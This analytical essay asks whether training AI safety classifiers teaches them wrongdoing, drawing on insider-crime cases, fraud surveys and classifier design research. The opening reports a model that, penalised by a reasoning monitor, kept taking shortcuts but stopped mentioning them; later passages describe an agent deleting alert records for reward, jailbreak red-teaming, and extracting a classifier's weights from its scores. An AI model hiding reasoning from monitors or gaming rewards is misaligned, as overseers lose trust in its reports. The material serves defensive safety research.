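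In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence about shortcuts, although the run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The comparison doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common, since training that rewards them could have that effect with or without a penalty.

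The detector learned nothing from this training, while the model it was supposed to restrain learned what not to write in its reasoning. A developer can instead read the reasoning without penalising it, or have a detector flag it for a person to investigate. As long as the detector's verdicts don't affect the reward, training gives the model no incentive to hide its shortcuts from the detector.

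## What did compliance and security insiders who turned to crime exploit?

Most of the compliance and security insiders described here used either confidential information from their jobs or their knowledge of what their employer checked and when. They relied on this access much more than on any skill at the offence. Courts and regulators leave detailed records of such cases, so they are a natural place to look for signs that learning to catch wrongdoing teaches people how to commit it. The records only cover people who got caught, so the most skilful may be missing.

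### Access to secrets

Jose Luis Casero Sanchez joined Goldman Sachs in Warsaw in 2019 as a senior compliance analyst. The bank gave him information about its clients' mergers and other deals so that he could help stop employees from leaking it or trading on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, alleged in a lawsuit that he traded on it himself before at least 45 of these deals and made more than $471,000 (SEC, 2021).

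Buying shares before a merger becomes public takes a brokerage account and very little skill, but a compliance job might teach someone how to avoid notice while doing it. Casero Sanchez allegedly spread his trades across four accounts in his parents' names and kept most trades small, presumably because he knew that large, well-timed trades attract attention. Many people outside compliance could have guessed that, and the SEC still connected the accounts by analysing the trading. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2022), access logs and other records also showed that he had the relevant information before he traded on each deal.

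He never responded to the civil lawsuit, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided it without a trial. Its *Default Judgment* (2022) ordered him to give up the profits and pay interest and a penalty of three times the profits, about $1.9 million in all, and dismissed the claim against his parents. SEC staff asked in 2024 for an order barring him from the securities industry, but as of April 2026 the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-21152* listed no final decision.

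In an earlier case at the same bank, the accused employee's job was closer to building a detector. Yue Han worked in Goldman Sachs's compliance department in the United States, where he helped develop software to monitor employees for misconduct, including insider trading. The SEC (2016) alleged that this work gave him access to emails about clients' upcoming mergers, and that he traded on what he read. Without admitting or denying the allegations, he agreed to give up $468,131 in alleged profits and accept a ban from the industry. The SEC's announcement doesn't explain how investigators first noticed the trades.

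The SEC alleges that Han traded on information in emails while he was building software to read those emails and detect insider trading. Anyone else with access to the emails could have made the same trades, even if they had never thought about how to detect insider trading. The allegation therefore doesn't show that building the detector taught him insider trading.

Two employees of the bank Capital One used the kind of data that a card-fraud model takes as input. One of them, Nan Huang, was a data analyst in the fraud department with access to a database of card purchases by millions of customers. According to the SEC (2016), he searched it thousands of times to work out how much retailers and other companies were selling, then traded their shares before they published their results. This took more skill than Casero Sanchez's scheme, because Huang had to estimate a company's revenue from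 a sample of its customers. But that is a financial analyst's skill, and a marketing employee with the same database could have done the same.

Capital One discovered the activity in 2015 and fired Huang, who left for China within days. A civil jury found him liable the next year, and the court ordered him to pay $13.5 million. Authorities arrested him at San Francisco airport in 2023, and he was sentenced to two years in prison in February 2024. *Former Capital One Analyst Sentenced for Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2024) puts his own profits at over $1.4 million and the whole scheme's at over $3.1 million. The civil court ordered him to give up $4.4 million in profits, so his profits were evidently calculated differently in the two cases. His co-worker Bonan Huang agreed to pay more than $4.7 million without admitting or denying the allegations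 (SEC, *Former Capital One Employee to Pay $4.7 Million to Settle Insider Trading*, 2015).

Some insiders exploited advance knowledge of what would be checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of American audit firms. Between 2015 and 2017, people who worked there or had recently left to join the accounting firm KPMG gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff could then review those audits before the inspectors did. They could benefit from the lists without knowing how inspectors judge an audit, because they knew which audits would be inspected. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against several of the people involved.

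### Knowledge of the controls

Société Générale hired Jérôme Kerviel in 2000 to work in its middle office, and he later became a junior trader, according to the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Middle-office staff at the bank record traders' deals and make the first checks on their positions and earnings. Kerviel may well have learned there how to deceive the staff who check traders, but the court mentions the job only as his starting position.

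Traders on his desk were together allowed to risk €125 million, but by January 2008 he had bet about €49 billion on European share indices rising. He used what he knew to hide the risk, entering invented trades that appeared to cancel it out and deleting them before anyone was due to confirm them. Société Générale's internal inquiry report, *Mission Green* (2008), lists 947 of these invented trades and 124 other false entries or pairs of entries that concealed his earnings. The bank checked some of these other entries only at the end of the month, and he usually removed those within days.

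This resembles the thief who splits a payment to get past the payment scorer. Kerviel could also edit the records that the checks relied on.

He also benefited from weak or missing controls. Nobody routinely checked cancelled trades, and for about two and a half months in 2007 his desk had no direct manager. When the Eurex exchange asked the bank about his trading that November, the division responsible for professional conduct relied on his explanations. He forged emails seven times to support his answers to questions. In January 2008, an employee asked him about eight suspicious trades and later admitted not having understood his explanation. Much of the fraud therefore depended on lying to busy people, which requires no special knowledge of controls.

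In its report, the bank was frank about its own failures, even though it was seeking damages from Kerviel and so had a reason to emphasise how cleverly he had hidden his trades. A later court was harsher, finding that the bank had allowed a deficient system to develop, which made the offences possible.

The check that exposed Kerviel used an older copy of the records. On 8 January, the back office sent its data to the accounting department, which used them to calculate how much capital the bank must hold against possible losses. Kerviel cancelled the eight trades on the evening of 9 January, and the alert on the bank's daily risk report disappeared. But the capital calculation still used the 8 January data, and on 15 January it showed a far higher exposure than expected. Within days the bank found the hidden bets. It lost €6.4 billion closing them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits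 he had hidden in 2007.

The inquiry found no sign that Kerviel had taken money from the bank, though his schemes raised his reported earnings and therefore the bonus he could hope for. A Paris court convicted him in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt rendu le 24 octobre 2012* (2012), which upheld the conviction. He served about 150 days, DW reports. In 2016 a different court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's failings. In 2021 the Cour de cassation upheld his dismissal for serious misconduct.

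#### The lottery programmer

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied American state lotteries with computers that draw random numbers. He wrote software for those computers and added code that made the winning numbers predictable on a few days of the year. Accomplices bought tickets with the numbers he gave them. *Tipton brothers plead guilty to lottery scam* (Boshart, 2017) reports that he pleaded guilty in 2017 to a scheme that obtained $2.2 million by fixing lotteries in five states.

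Of these insiders, Tipton best fits Schneier's picture of the security professional who can't enter a shop without noticing how to rob it. He told the judge that he had written the code while "trying to see if I could do it" and hadn't known whether he would ever use it. He had good reason to describe his crime as a technical experiment, since doing so might have reduced his sentence. But if his account is true, he created the means to cheat before he decided to cheat.

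The association submitted its software for outside checks before a lottery used it, but the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) alleges that the machines in Wisconsin contained an altered file, not the one the association had submitted. An accomplice told investigators that Tipton had explained how he got the altered file past an outside auditor. Getting it past the auditor would have required a good understanding of what the auditor checked.

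But he also needed his job to act on what he knew. He had built the software and had occasional remote access to the machines to maintain them. A security expert at another company might have thought of the same trick without being able to carry it out.

Collecting the money was harder because Tipton, as a lottery official, wasn't supposed to play and needed other people to claim the prizes. Iowa's lottery refused to pay a 2010 jackpot of $14.3 million to people who wanted to claim it anonymously, and the investigation that followed led to him. A co-worker recognised him in a video of the ticket purchase, according to Western Iowa Today. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned an earlier conviction after his lawyer argued that prosecutors had brought the charges too late. He then pleaded guilty, received a sentence of up to 25 years and left prison on parole in July 2022, according to Business Record's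 *Man behind largest lottery scam in U.S. history paroled from Iowa prison* (2022).

### Skill in the offence itself

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so an attacker can demand money to unlock them. Attackers often also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Attacked companies may hire incident responders to investigate and restore their systems, and a negotiator to deal with the attackers.

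Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, an incident response firm, while Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked as ransomware negotiators at DigitalMint. In 2023 the three used BlackCat ransomware to attack American companies. According to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, which is based partly on court filings, Goldberg broke into the victims' networks, Martin stole data and locked the files, and Martino negotiated the ransoms and laundered the money.

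Each of them committed the kind of offence that he or his employer helped other companies deal with. Prosecutors said the men had special skills in protecting computers against the type of harm they caused. Incident responders study the traces attackers leave to learn how they got into a network, which probably helps with breaking into one. This is the best human evidence here that learning to deal with an attack can also teach someone how to carry it out. But prosecutors had a reason to stress the men's expertise, because it makes the betrayal worse, and they don't establish that the men gained it from their jobs. Martin joined DigitalMint only after the conspiracy had begun, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

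The men also didn't need to write the ransomware. BlackCat's developers maintained the software and an extortion website, and let other criminals use both for 20% of any ransom. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* says that criminals targeted more than 1,000 victims in this way. Most of those criminals presumably had no background in defending companies. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that the three professionals attacked several companies, but only one paid.

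That victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. After the developers took their cut, the three men split the remaining $960,000 or so evenly. The Justice Department announced four-year prison sentences for Goldberg and Martin on 30 April 2026. Goldberg had fled abroad, and the FBI followed him through ten countries. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July. Both employers said they fired the men after learning of the federal investigations, so it seems neither firm had caught them.

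#### What Martino earned from secrets

Martino received the longer sentence because he had a second scheme. While DigitalMint's clients paid for his help negotiating with BlackCat attackers, he secretly sold those attackers information about how much the clients' insurance would cover and what they were prepared to pay. The five clients he betrayed paid ransoms totalling about $75.25 million, according to American Banker, including $26.79 million from a nonprofit. Some would have paid a great deal anyway, so his leaks can't account for the whole sum.

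His case allows a rough comparison of what skill and access earned the same man in the same year. He took part in attacks on companies, and his share of the one that succeeded was about $320,000. Investigators have seized about $10 million in assets that the Justice Department says he obtained through his crimes. The department doesn't divide that sum between the two schemes, but the $320,000 could explain only a small part of it, so he apparently made far more from his clients' secrets than from his skill at extortion.

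### How far the comparison with AI goes

These people got training, information and opportunities from the same jobs, so we can't tell from their cases how much learning to detect an offence contributed. A human equivalent of comparing two copies of a model would be to take employees with equal access, train only some of them to spot insider trading, and count how many in each group could commit it successfully. The cases of Casero Sanchez, Han and Nan Huang at least suggest that such training would make little difference to a crime that depends mostly on having information early. The cases of Tipton and the ransomware attackers suggest that it could matter more for technically difficult crimes.

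AI developers can separate knowledge of fraud from the access needed to commit it, which employers usually can't do with their staff. For example, they can train a model on a million fraudulent payments without giving it any way to send a payment. The table compares what the human insiders used with what two kinds of AI system would normally have: a classifier that outputs only a label, like HaloGuard, and a general-purpose agent assigned to compliance work.

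| What insiders used | Label-only classifier | General agent doing compliance work |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Processes them but can only output a label | Can read them and may be able to send or act on them |
| Knowledge of the controls | Contains its own decision rule, which someone with its weights could study | Knows whatever its instructions and files contain, and perhaps how to look for more |
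| Skill in the offence | Has no way to use any | Has the underlying model's skills, whatever its compliance training added |
| A motive | None by default | None by default, though training can produce harmful inclinations |
| A way to benefit | None | Depends on which accounts and tools it can use |

Casero Sanchez could not have bought any shares if he had only been able to mark each employee's trade as permitted or forbidden. A classifier's limited output protects against this kind of insider crime, even if the classifier has learned a lot about the offence. But an engineer who builds one may need to read the confidential emails it will screen, as Han allegedly did, and could misuse them even though the software itself has no motives.

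A detector's verdicts can also leak. Martino gave the attackers information much like a detector's threshold, because with it they could demand as much as a victim would pay without having to guess the amount. A fraud model's scores can help a thief in the same way.

A general agent is much closer to a human insider. To investigate suspicious trades, it might need to search employees' emails, look up customers' accounts and write to colleagues. It may already have the skills needed for an offence, as Mythos Preview did for attacks on software. The job would then probably contribute to any wrongdoing mainly by giving the agent access, as it did for most of these people. The company can at least log everything the agent does, and access logs helped prove the case against Casero Sanchez. Limits on what one agent may do alone would also help.

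The lack of human motives, such as a need to pay off debts, is less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier that only outputs labels. The models trained on insecure code became misaligned without standing to gain anything. Training can also reward an agent for something other than what its employer wants, which is roughly what Kerviel's bonus did. Suppose a bank trains an agent by rewarding it for each alert it resolves, and the agent can edit the records that trigger alerts. Deleting a record would then bring the same reward as investigating it. An agent could learn to delete records without wanting money or understanding that it was helping someone commit fraud.

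Copies of one AI agent are also more likely than separate employees to share a fault. Suppose that one compliance analyst in a thousand would trade on secrets. A bank that hires 100 analysts independently has about a 10% chance of employing at least one who would, and will rarely employ several. If it instead uses 100 copies of a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being inclined to misuse secrets, the bank has only a 0.1% chance of a problem. But if the model does have that inclination, so do all 100 copies and the copies at every other bank that uses it. The copies wouldn't behave identically, because they would see different emails and instructions. Even so, a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, like the misalignment that showed up on a fishing trip but not on a road trip, could pass every test and then affect many banks at once.

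## How often do people trained to catch wrongdoing commit it?

The cases of Casero Sanchez, Tipton and the ransomware negotiators show that people who catch wrongdoing for a living sometimes commit it, but not how often. Ten convicted compliance officers would be one in 1,000 if there were 10,000 in total, but one in 100,000 if there were a million. Such cases also get more attention because a fraud investigator who commits fraud makes a better story than a salesman who does.

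### Frauds by internal auditors

Internal auditors check their own organisation's records and controls, partly to catch fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked examiners to describe the largest case each had recently investigated in which somebody defrauded their own employer. Its report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 of these cases.

In 2,087 cases, the examiner gave the main culprit's department. Internal auditors committed seven of these frauds, or 0.3%, while operations and accounting staff committed 13% each. This makes internal auditors look very honest, but there are also very few of them. Comparing them with the average employee means dividing their share of the frauds by their share of the staff:

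relative rate = share of frauds / share of employees

ACFE counted frauds but not employees, so the second number is missing. The table shows how much that number matters. The last column allows for chance, which has a large effect on a count as small as seven.

| Internal auditors per 1,000 employees | Rate of detected fraud, relative to the average employee | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
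| 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

Without the missing number, the seven cases show only that internal auditors commit a small part of the fraud that examiners find. An individual auditor could be more or less likely to commit fraud than an individual accountant. Even if auditors do have a low rate of fraud, the reason might be limited opportunity more than honesty. ACFE attributes the many frauds in accounting and operations to those departments' broad access to assets and records. Auditors can usually read payment records but not make payments.

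The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and auditors may be better than others at hiding theirs. If examiners discovered half of other employees' frauds but only one in six of auditors', the true relative rates would be three times those in the table. Some groups seem to escape notice for longer. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because executives can override checks. Seven cases are too few to show whether auditors' frauds also last longer.

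The choice of cases may also affect the results. About 22% of the examiners who answered were internal auditors, and some might have been reluctant to investigate or report a colleague. Compliance has no category of its own, so its staff could account for anywhere from none to many of the 129 cases listed under "other" departments. The ransomware negotiators' attacks would not have counted, because the victims were other companies.

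### Share trading by SEC staff

The SEC employs people to catch insider trading, and some of them learn about investigations long before the public does. In 2009 its Inspector General criticised two of its lawyers for their share trading, though prosecutors brought no charges. The agency then began to require employees to get approval before trading and to have their brokers send reports. These records let researchers study the whole workforce, not just the people who got caught.

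Rajgopal and White (2015), in *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees*, obtained these records through a freedom of information request and analysed 7,197 trades made between 2009 and 2011. They compared each investment's return over the year after the trade with the return that a standard model predicted from the overall market and the company's size, valuation and recent performance.

The American shares that SEC staff bought beat the prediction by 0.56%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The shares they sold fell short of it by 7.97%. An investor who copied their purchases and bet against the shares they sold would therefore have beaten the prediction by about 8.5% a year, entirely because the staff were good at selling before prices fell.

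That could reflect luck, skill or inside information. Rajgopal and White doubt it was skill, because skilled investors should also choose good shares to buy. They also found that SEC employees were much more likely than other investors to sell shares in the run-up to 12 enforcement actions. For five companies including General Electric, 62% of the employees' trades were sales, compared with 50% among all investors, according to Treasury & Risk (2014).

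The SEC replied that its ethics office had approved every trade in advance and that most of the sales were compulsory, because employees must sell their shares in a company before they work on an investigation of it. Rajgopal answered that this policy "basically hardwires the possibility of insider trading" (Gandel, 2014, *Does the SEC force its employees to insider trade?*). If the SEC is right, its employees gained from their access to secrets without being inclined to misuse them.

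Rajgopal and White object that compulsory sales before investigations can't explain such a broad pattern. But another rule may explain part of it. Gandel writes that in 2010 the SEC banned its staff from owning bank shares. In the data, employees sold $2.4 million of bank shares and bought only $0.3 million. Some of these sales may look well timed only because bank shares did badly in 2011, shortly after the ban.

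The SEC removed all names and job titles, so the study can't show how many employees did anything wrong. One person making a hundred suspicious sales would look the same as a hundred people making one each. The study also can't show whether investigators did better than staff who had never learned to spot insider trading. In their later summary, *Stock Trades of SEC Employees* (2017), Rajgopal and White put the average gain at $600 per employee per year and say that innocent explanations remain possible.

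The records also contain only the trades the agency knew about. An SEC economist failed to get advance approval for some trades, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC OIG Investigative Summary* (2025). Someone who wanted to trade on secrets would have good reason to avoid asking for approval too.

### Whether training changes conduct

Many companies teach fraud awareness to ordinary employees without changing what they have access to. In principle, this makes it easier to separate the effect of learning about fraud from the effect of having the opportunity to commit it.

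Frauds in ACFE's survey caused a median loss of $85,000 and lasted a median of 12 months at organisations that trained their employees, compared with $141,000 and 15 months at those that didn't. If the training taught people how to steal, we might expect larger and longer frauds where employers provide it. But employers chose whether to provide it, and those that did differ in other ways.

Larger organisations were more likely to train their staff: 77% of those with at least 100 employees did, compared with 25% of smaller ones. But median losses varied only between $100,000 and $126,000 across the size groups, so size alone probably explains little of the gap in losses between organisations that trained their staff and those that didn't.

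A more likely explanation is that well-run organisations do many sensible things at once. ACFE looked at 18 anti-fraud measures, and each was associated with lower losses. Losses were 40% lower at organisations with fraud training and 36% lower at those with employee support programmes. Support programmes may prevent some fraud by helping people with debts or addictions, but they seem unlikely to prevent almost as much as fraud training does, so both are probably signs of a well-run organisation.

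A lower median loss also doesn't mean less fraud. Suppose a company suffers three frauds, of $50,000, $141,000 and $400,000, so the median is $141,000. If training then led to two more, of $20,000 and $85,000, the median would fall to $85,000 even though the company had lost more money. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the survey can't show whether training makes fraud more or less common.

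ACFE also reports that 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received training, and concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to provide such a tip. This overlooks how common the training was. Since 67% of all the organisations trained their employees, about 67% of the tipsters would have been trained even if it made no difference. Comparing the two groups properly gives

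(0.71/0.67) / (0.29/0.33) ≈ 1.2

Employee tips were therefore about 1.2 times as common, per fraud, where employers provided training. That fits a small benefit from training, but employers careful enough to provide it may also be better at listening to their staff.

A 2010 change to the qualifying exam for American investment advisers provides better evidence. The new version gave less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had taken the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

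This comparison removes most differences between employers, which the ACFE figures can't do. Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable and not just which rules they knew, so it seems to have made them less inclined to misconduct. Studying the rules might also have lowered the recorded rate by helping some advisers hide their misconduct, though this seems less plausible. However, the exam taught advisers how they should behave, while someone learning to detect fraud may spend much more time on how fraudsters work and little on ethics.

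### Good liars and good lie detectors

None of these figures measures how skilled people are at wrongdoing. Psychologists have measured skill at lying, and Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, compared it with skill at catching lies. They mention the old belief that a poacher makes a good gamekeeper, and note that nobody had shown it to be true for deception.

Researchers put 51 adults into groups of five or six and first asked for their opinions on subjects such as banning smoking in public places. In each round, a card told one person to spend about 20 seconds defending either their real opinion or its opposite. The others judged whether the speaker was sincere. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

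The researchers scored each judge with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher shares become positive numbers. A judge who labels 60% of lies and 45% of truths as lies has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.13), or 0.38. A judge who labels everything a lie catches every liar but gets no credit for it, because that judge can't tell lies from truths. The same formula, applied to the others' judgments of a speaker, measures how easily they could tell that speaker's lies from truths.

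The two scores had a correlation of −0.35, so people who were better at catching lies also tended to be harder to catch lying. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of −0.47 in a second experiment with 75 people. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in one skill accounted for about 12% and 22% of the differences in the other, so many good detectors must have been poor liars.

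General ability could explain the similar link among Costa and Vicente's ten language models, but intelligence doesn't seem to explain the link in people. In the first experiment, 31 of the participants took an intelligence test, and their scores had no clear relation to either skill, though that is too few people to rule out a moderate effect.

Wright and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no link between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies, though the judges in those studies did not interact with the speakers. Reviews of earlier research also found that people's ability to detect lies varies hardly more than it would by chance. If that is right, there is little real difference between people in this ability that skill at lying could be related to. In the two experiments, judges were right only 54% and 51% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

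Dolan (2025) reports in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* that a Romanian team later used the same game with 60 members of the public and 80 prisoners. The team found the link among the public, though it was not particularly strong, and no significant link among the prisoners. A study of 80 people could easily miss a weak link. But if experience of deception reliably improved both skills, prisoners would be among the first people in whom one would expect to see the link.

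Even a reliable correlation between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies would not show which produces the other. In the 2015 experiment, people who considered lying more acceptable were better at it, perhaps because they had practised more. That practice might also teach them what to look for in other liars, in which case committing the offence would teach detection. Alternatively, both skills may depend on working out what other people are thinking.

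None of these experiments trained people to detect lies and then tested their lying. Untrained people detect lies only slightly better than chance, so such an experiment would first need a course that improves detection. Otherwise, participants would have no new skill to carry over into lying.

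## How should safety classifiers be built, tested and shared in light of this?

Companies that build safety classifiers have to choose designs without knowing how much skill at wrongdoing, if any, the training gives a model. Some designs that would protect against this risk require few extra resources, and developers already use them for other reasons.

### What the detector can output

If detection training does teach a model to commit wrongdoing, the simplest protection is a detector that can output only labels, so it can't act on what it learned. Someone who stole such a classifier, such as HaloGuard, would have to attach a new output layer before it could write anything.

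A conventional classifier is less flexible than one that can read a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers its policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to retrain it. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it runs, so a gaming forum can give it a rule about posts on cheating and a review site can give it one about fake reviews. It also writes out its reasoning, which lets a moderator see why it flagged something. It has to remain a complete language model to read new policies and explain its decisions.

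However, OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. For a harm that is well understood and changes slowly, such a classifier may be more accurate as well as less capable of doing anything else.

A detector can be smaller still if it borrows the work of the model it guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a probe that reads a chat model's internal activations as it writes an answer. After each token, the probe computes

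p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is a list of activations, W holds one weight for each, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. This is the payment scorer's formula with many more features. During training, the researchers average the score over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd word doesn't mark a whole answer as harmful.

Fitting the probe changes only W and b, not the chat model, so it can't make the chat model more skilled at wrongdoing or more willing to commit it. Someone who stole W and b couldn't use them without the chat model.

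But a developer can use a probe only with access to the model's activations, and must refit it whenever the model changes. The probe can detect only what the chat model already represents internally. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes did about as well as small separate classifiers, and that the two together were more accurate than either alone.

### Separate weights and the training loss

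A developer could avoid paying to run a second model by training the assistant itself to detect harm, but this training can change what the assistant writes, as it did with the mathematics critics. OpenAI's classifiers also became slightly less safe as chatbots. Fine-tuning a separate copy as the detector leaves the assistant unchanged. The developer also has to keep the detector's verdicts out of the assistant's reward, or the assistant may learn to hide what the detector looks for.

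The loss matters too. A loss computed only on the verdict gives a detector no direct push towards writing harmful text, but Anthropic's first published classifiers didn't all use one. For the classifier that checks a chatbot's answers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used

loss = λ × (next-token loss on the text) + (verdict loss, summed over every token)

The first part trains the network to predict the text, including the harmful answers. The researchers added it as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its labels too narrowly. How much the network learns from this part depends on its weight, λ. Suppose a harmful answer has 500 tokens, with an average next-token loss of 2 and an average verdict loss of 0.3 per token. If λ is 1, predicting the harmful text accounts for 1,000 of the total loss of 1,150. If λ is 0.01, it accounts for 10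 of 160.

The extra term probably does little harm while such a classifier stays on the company's servers and returns only scores. It would matter more if someone stole or published the weights. A developer who plans to publish them could compute the first part on harmless examples only and check how much that lowers accuracy.

### The training data as a hazard

Sharma and colleagues start with a constitution, a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes questions that cover these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, and software rewords and translates the examples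 to add variety. A helpful-only model also writes attacks for the classifiers to learn from.

The company needs a helpful-only model because an ordinary chat model would refuse to write much of the harmful half of the training data. So before the classifier exists, the company has a model that will answer dangerous questions and a collection of its answers, either of which would help a criminal far more than the classifier would.

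The collection therefore needs much the same protection as the helpful-only model's weights, with few people allowed to read it and a log of who does. An engineer who builds a weapons classifier has the kind of privileged access that Yue Han allegedly misused. Because the examples come from written rules, the company could delete them after training and generate new ones when it needs them. Generating them again would take computing time, and deleting the originals would make it harder to find out why the classifier made a particular mistake.

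Using fewer harmful examples would also reduce the hazard, but Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more misuse when trained on more data and on more varied versions of it.

The material for grading tests may be more sensitive than the training examples. To score attempts to break the system, the researchers had language models list the key information that a detailed harmful answer would contain. Such a list would help an amateur who can't tell correct instructions from wrong ones much more than a high score from the classifier would. The score is little help because the classifier learns to recognise restricted subjects and never has to check whether instructions would work.

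### What these classifiers cost

The main cost to users is harmless conversations that the classifiers block. Anthropic has reduced it a great deal.

| Version | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% |
| Improved 2025 version, all weapons of mass destruction | about 1.74% |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than with no classifier |
| 2026 version with probes | 0.05% |

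Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38%, but their rules also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 1.74% may be the fairer comparison. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals affect chemists more than other users.

The improved 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the chatbot. The 2026 system saves most of that by checking in two stages. In an early version, a small classifier read everything and passed on about 10% to one that cost three times as much. If the larger one costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is

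0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing, and adding a probe to the second stage made the system another eight times cheaper.

The final system uses a fortieth as much compute as the researchers' own single-stage classifier. That classifier used about 50% more compute than the older design, so the reduction from the older design is about 27-fold. Part of that reduction comes from newer models and better engineering.

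Both teams paid outsiders to look for a method that reliably got detailed answers to a whole set of weapons questions. Nobody found one whose answers matched an unguarded model's on every question, in over 3,000 estimated hours of testing against the 2025 prototype or over 1,700 against the final 2026 system. But experts outside the programme broke the early two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

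It is harder to tell which design is better, because serious failures are rare. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one that reads the question and answer together. The rate fell by about half, but if the two designs were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Sharing weights and scores

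OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It worked on the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, argues that "organizations deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies." That freedom matters most for platforms too small to collect tens of thousands of labelled examples, though they still have to pay to run the model. OpenAI says that this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its own launches. To limit that use, it selects what to check with smaller classifiers.

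Anthropic has been more guarded. Sharma and colleagues outline their method but leave out some details "to preserve system security".

How much an outsider gains depends on what the developer shares. For example, the payment scorer's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of four weights, each multiplied by a known feature of the payment. Someone who sees the exact scores of four suitably different payments can therefore solve four equations for the four weights and recover the whole model.

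Someone who sees only whether each payment went through has to find the limit by trial and error. Suppose a thief wants to make the largest single payment to a new payee that will pass, and knows only that it lies between 1 and 100 times the usual amount. Halving the range each time would take about seven tries. The first three would all set off the alert, so a bank that blocks the card after one alert would stop the thief at the first try.

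A score shows an attacker whether a change to the input helped, even though no one can work out a language model's billions of weights from a few scores. Anyone with the weights can also make unlimited attempts in private, where no one can log the attempts or block their account. Sharma and colleagues withheld exact scores even from the people they paid to attack their system, telling them which answers had earned credit.

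Hiding a classifier's scores makes it less useful to honest users. A children's website and a forum for crime writers need different thresholds, and neither can set its own if the classifier returns only yes or no. Returning a few broad levels, such as Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", is a reasonable compromise.

The case for openness seems strongest where the offence is easy to produce anyway. Open language models already write scam emails, so a public scam classifier adds little to the supply. It does let scammers check which messages will get past it. A platform can make that less useful by fine-tuning its own copy, or by keeping its written policy private, since gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts depend on the policy. (A secret policy is unfair to users who want to know the rules.)

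The case for sharing classifiers openly is weakest for tools like the toxicity predictors that worried the OPCW's experts, which pick out rare harmful candidates that a person couldn't recognise unaided. Developers of such tools have good reason to keep them on their own servers, vet users and limit the number of queries.

### A test that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained to detect wrongdoing and the other trained on an unrelated labelling task. If the wrongdoing is scam emails, the unrelated task could be sorting the same number of product reviews by product type.

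The test would be more informative with a third copy that reads the same scam emails as the detector but learns to label something irrelevant, such as whether each email mentions a date. If this copy changed as much as the detector, the cause would be reading scams rather than learning to recognise them.

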